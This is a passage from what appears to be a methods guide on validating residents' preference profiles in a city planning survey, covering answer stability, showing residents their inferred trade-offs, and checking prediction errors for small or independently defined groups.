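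| How long a resident keeps a profile | Two answers in one session differ | Two answers weeks apart differ |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | 18% | 18% |
| For one session | 18% | 48% |
| For one answer | 48% | 48% |

If residents often answer the same question differently even within a session, they may be switching profiles or may be unsure. The other repeated questions can help analysts tell which. A resident who switches from the economy profile to the environment profile will tend to change several answers in the same direction, while random errors affect each answer separately. Unsure residents need an "undecided" button and their own noise level. For residents who switch, the analysts should find out what triggers the change and include it in the model.

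If answers are steady within a session but change over several weeks, the analysts should ask why before they average the two sessions. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of mind from changes due to tiredness or fluctuating attention. A resident who has since read about the health effects of exhaust fumes has a reason to replace the old answers, but one who was just tired the second time does not. If many residents have good reasons, the city should repeat the survey shortly before the decision and give the later answers more weight.

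#### Show people their profiles

People can recognise mistakes in a profile that statistical tests would miss. Most people won't know how to interpret a weight of 0.7 on cost, so the analysts should translate it into trade-offs, such as accepting seven extra points of emissions to save one point of cost. They can illustrate this with two actual plans and say which one scores higher under the profile.

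Each resident should see two unlabeled profiles, their own and another, and say which is closer. This is a better test than asking "Does this describe you?", because people readily agree with descriptions of themselves. If the profiles meant nothing, about 50 out of 100 residents would pick their own, and 60 or more would be unlikely. Residents should also be able to answer "neither" and explain why.

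If people choose "neither" because the trade-off is too extreme, the utility formula or the scales may be wrong, or the people may fall between two profiles. If they mention something not on the list of objectives, the city needs to add an objective. Some people will recognise their profile but wish cost had dominated their choices less. They should be able to revise their answers. But their description of themselves can also be wrong, so the analysts should check whether the revised weights predict new choices better than the old ones.

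#### Look at the people whom the model predicts worst

A good average can hide poor predictions for a minority, so the analysts should report the held-out score for every profile, starting with the smallest, and compare it with a single profile's score for the same people. In the Swiss survey, the cost group had 38 members, and its profile reproduced 81.6% of their choices. We can't tell how much the group gained from having its own profile without knowing what share of its members' choices the single comfort profile reproduced.

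The error is also hard to measure in small groups. Ten residents with three held-out answers each provide only 30 answers. If the model predicts 80% of them, the standard error is at least 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be below 70%. Halving that uncertainty requires four times as many answers, preferably from additional people.

Checking the average error in each inferred group is not enough. The algorithm puts people in the group that fits them best, so residents who fit no profile can end up scattered across all the groups, where their errors hardly affect any average. The analysts should also calculate the error for groups they can define without the model, such as wheelchair users, night-shift workers or people who live beside a main road, and list the people in the whole sample whose preferences the model predicts worst.

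If the errors are concentrated in one such group, the city should first interview some of its members. They may care about an objective that the survey left out, such as step-free access, or they may have found the questions hard to read. After correcting the survey, the analysts can recruit more people from the group and fit its weights separately. They should then adjust the group's share to match its actual size in the population, because the extra recruits would otherwise give it too much influence on the average.
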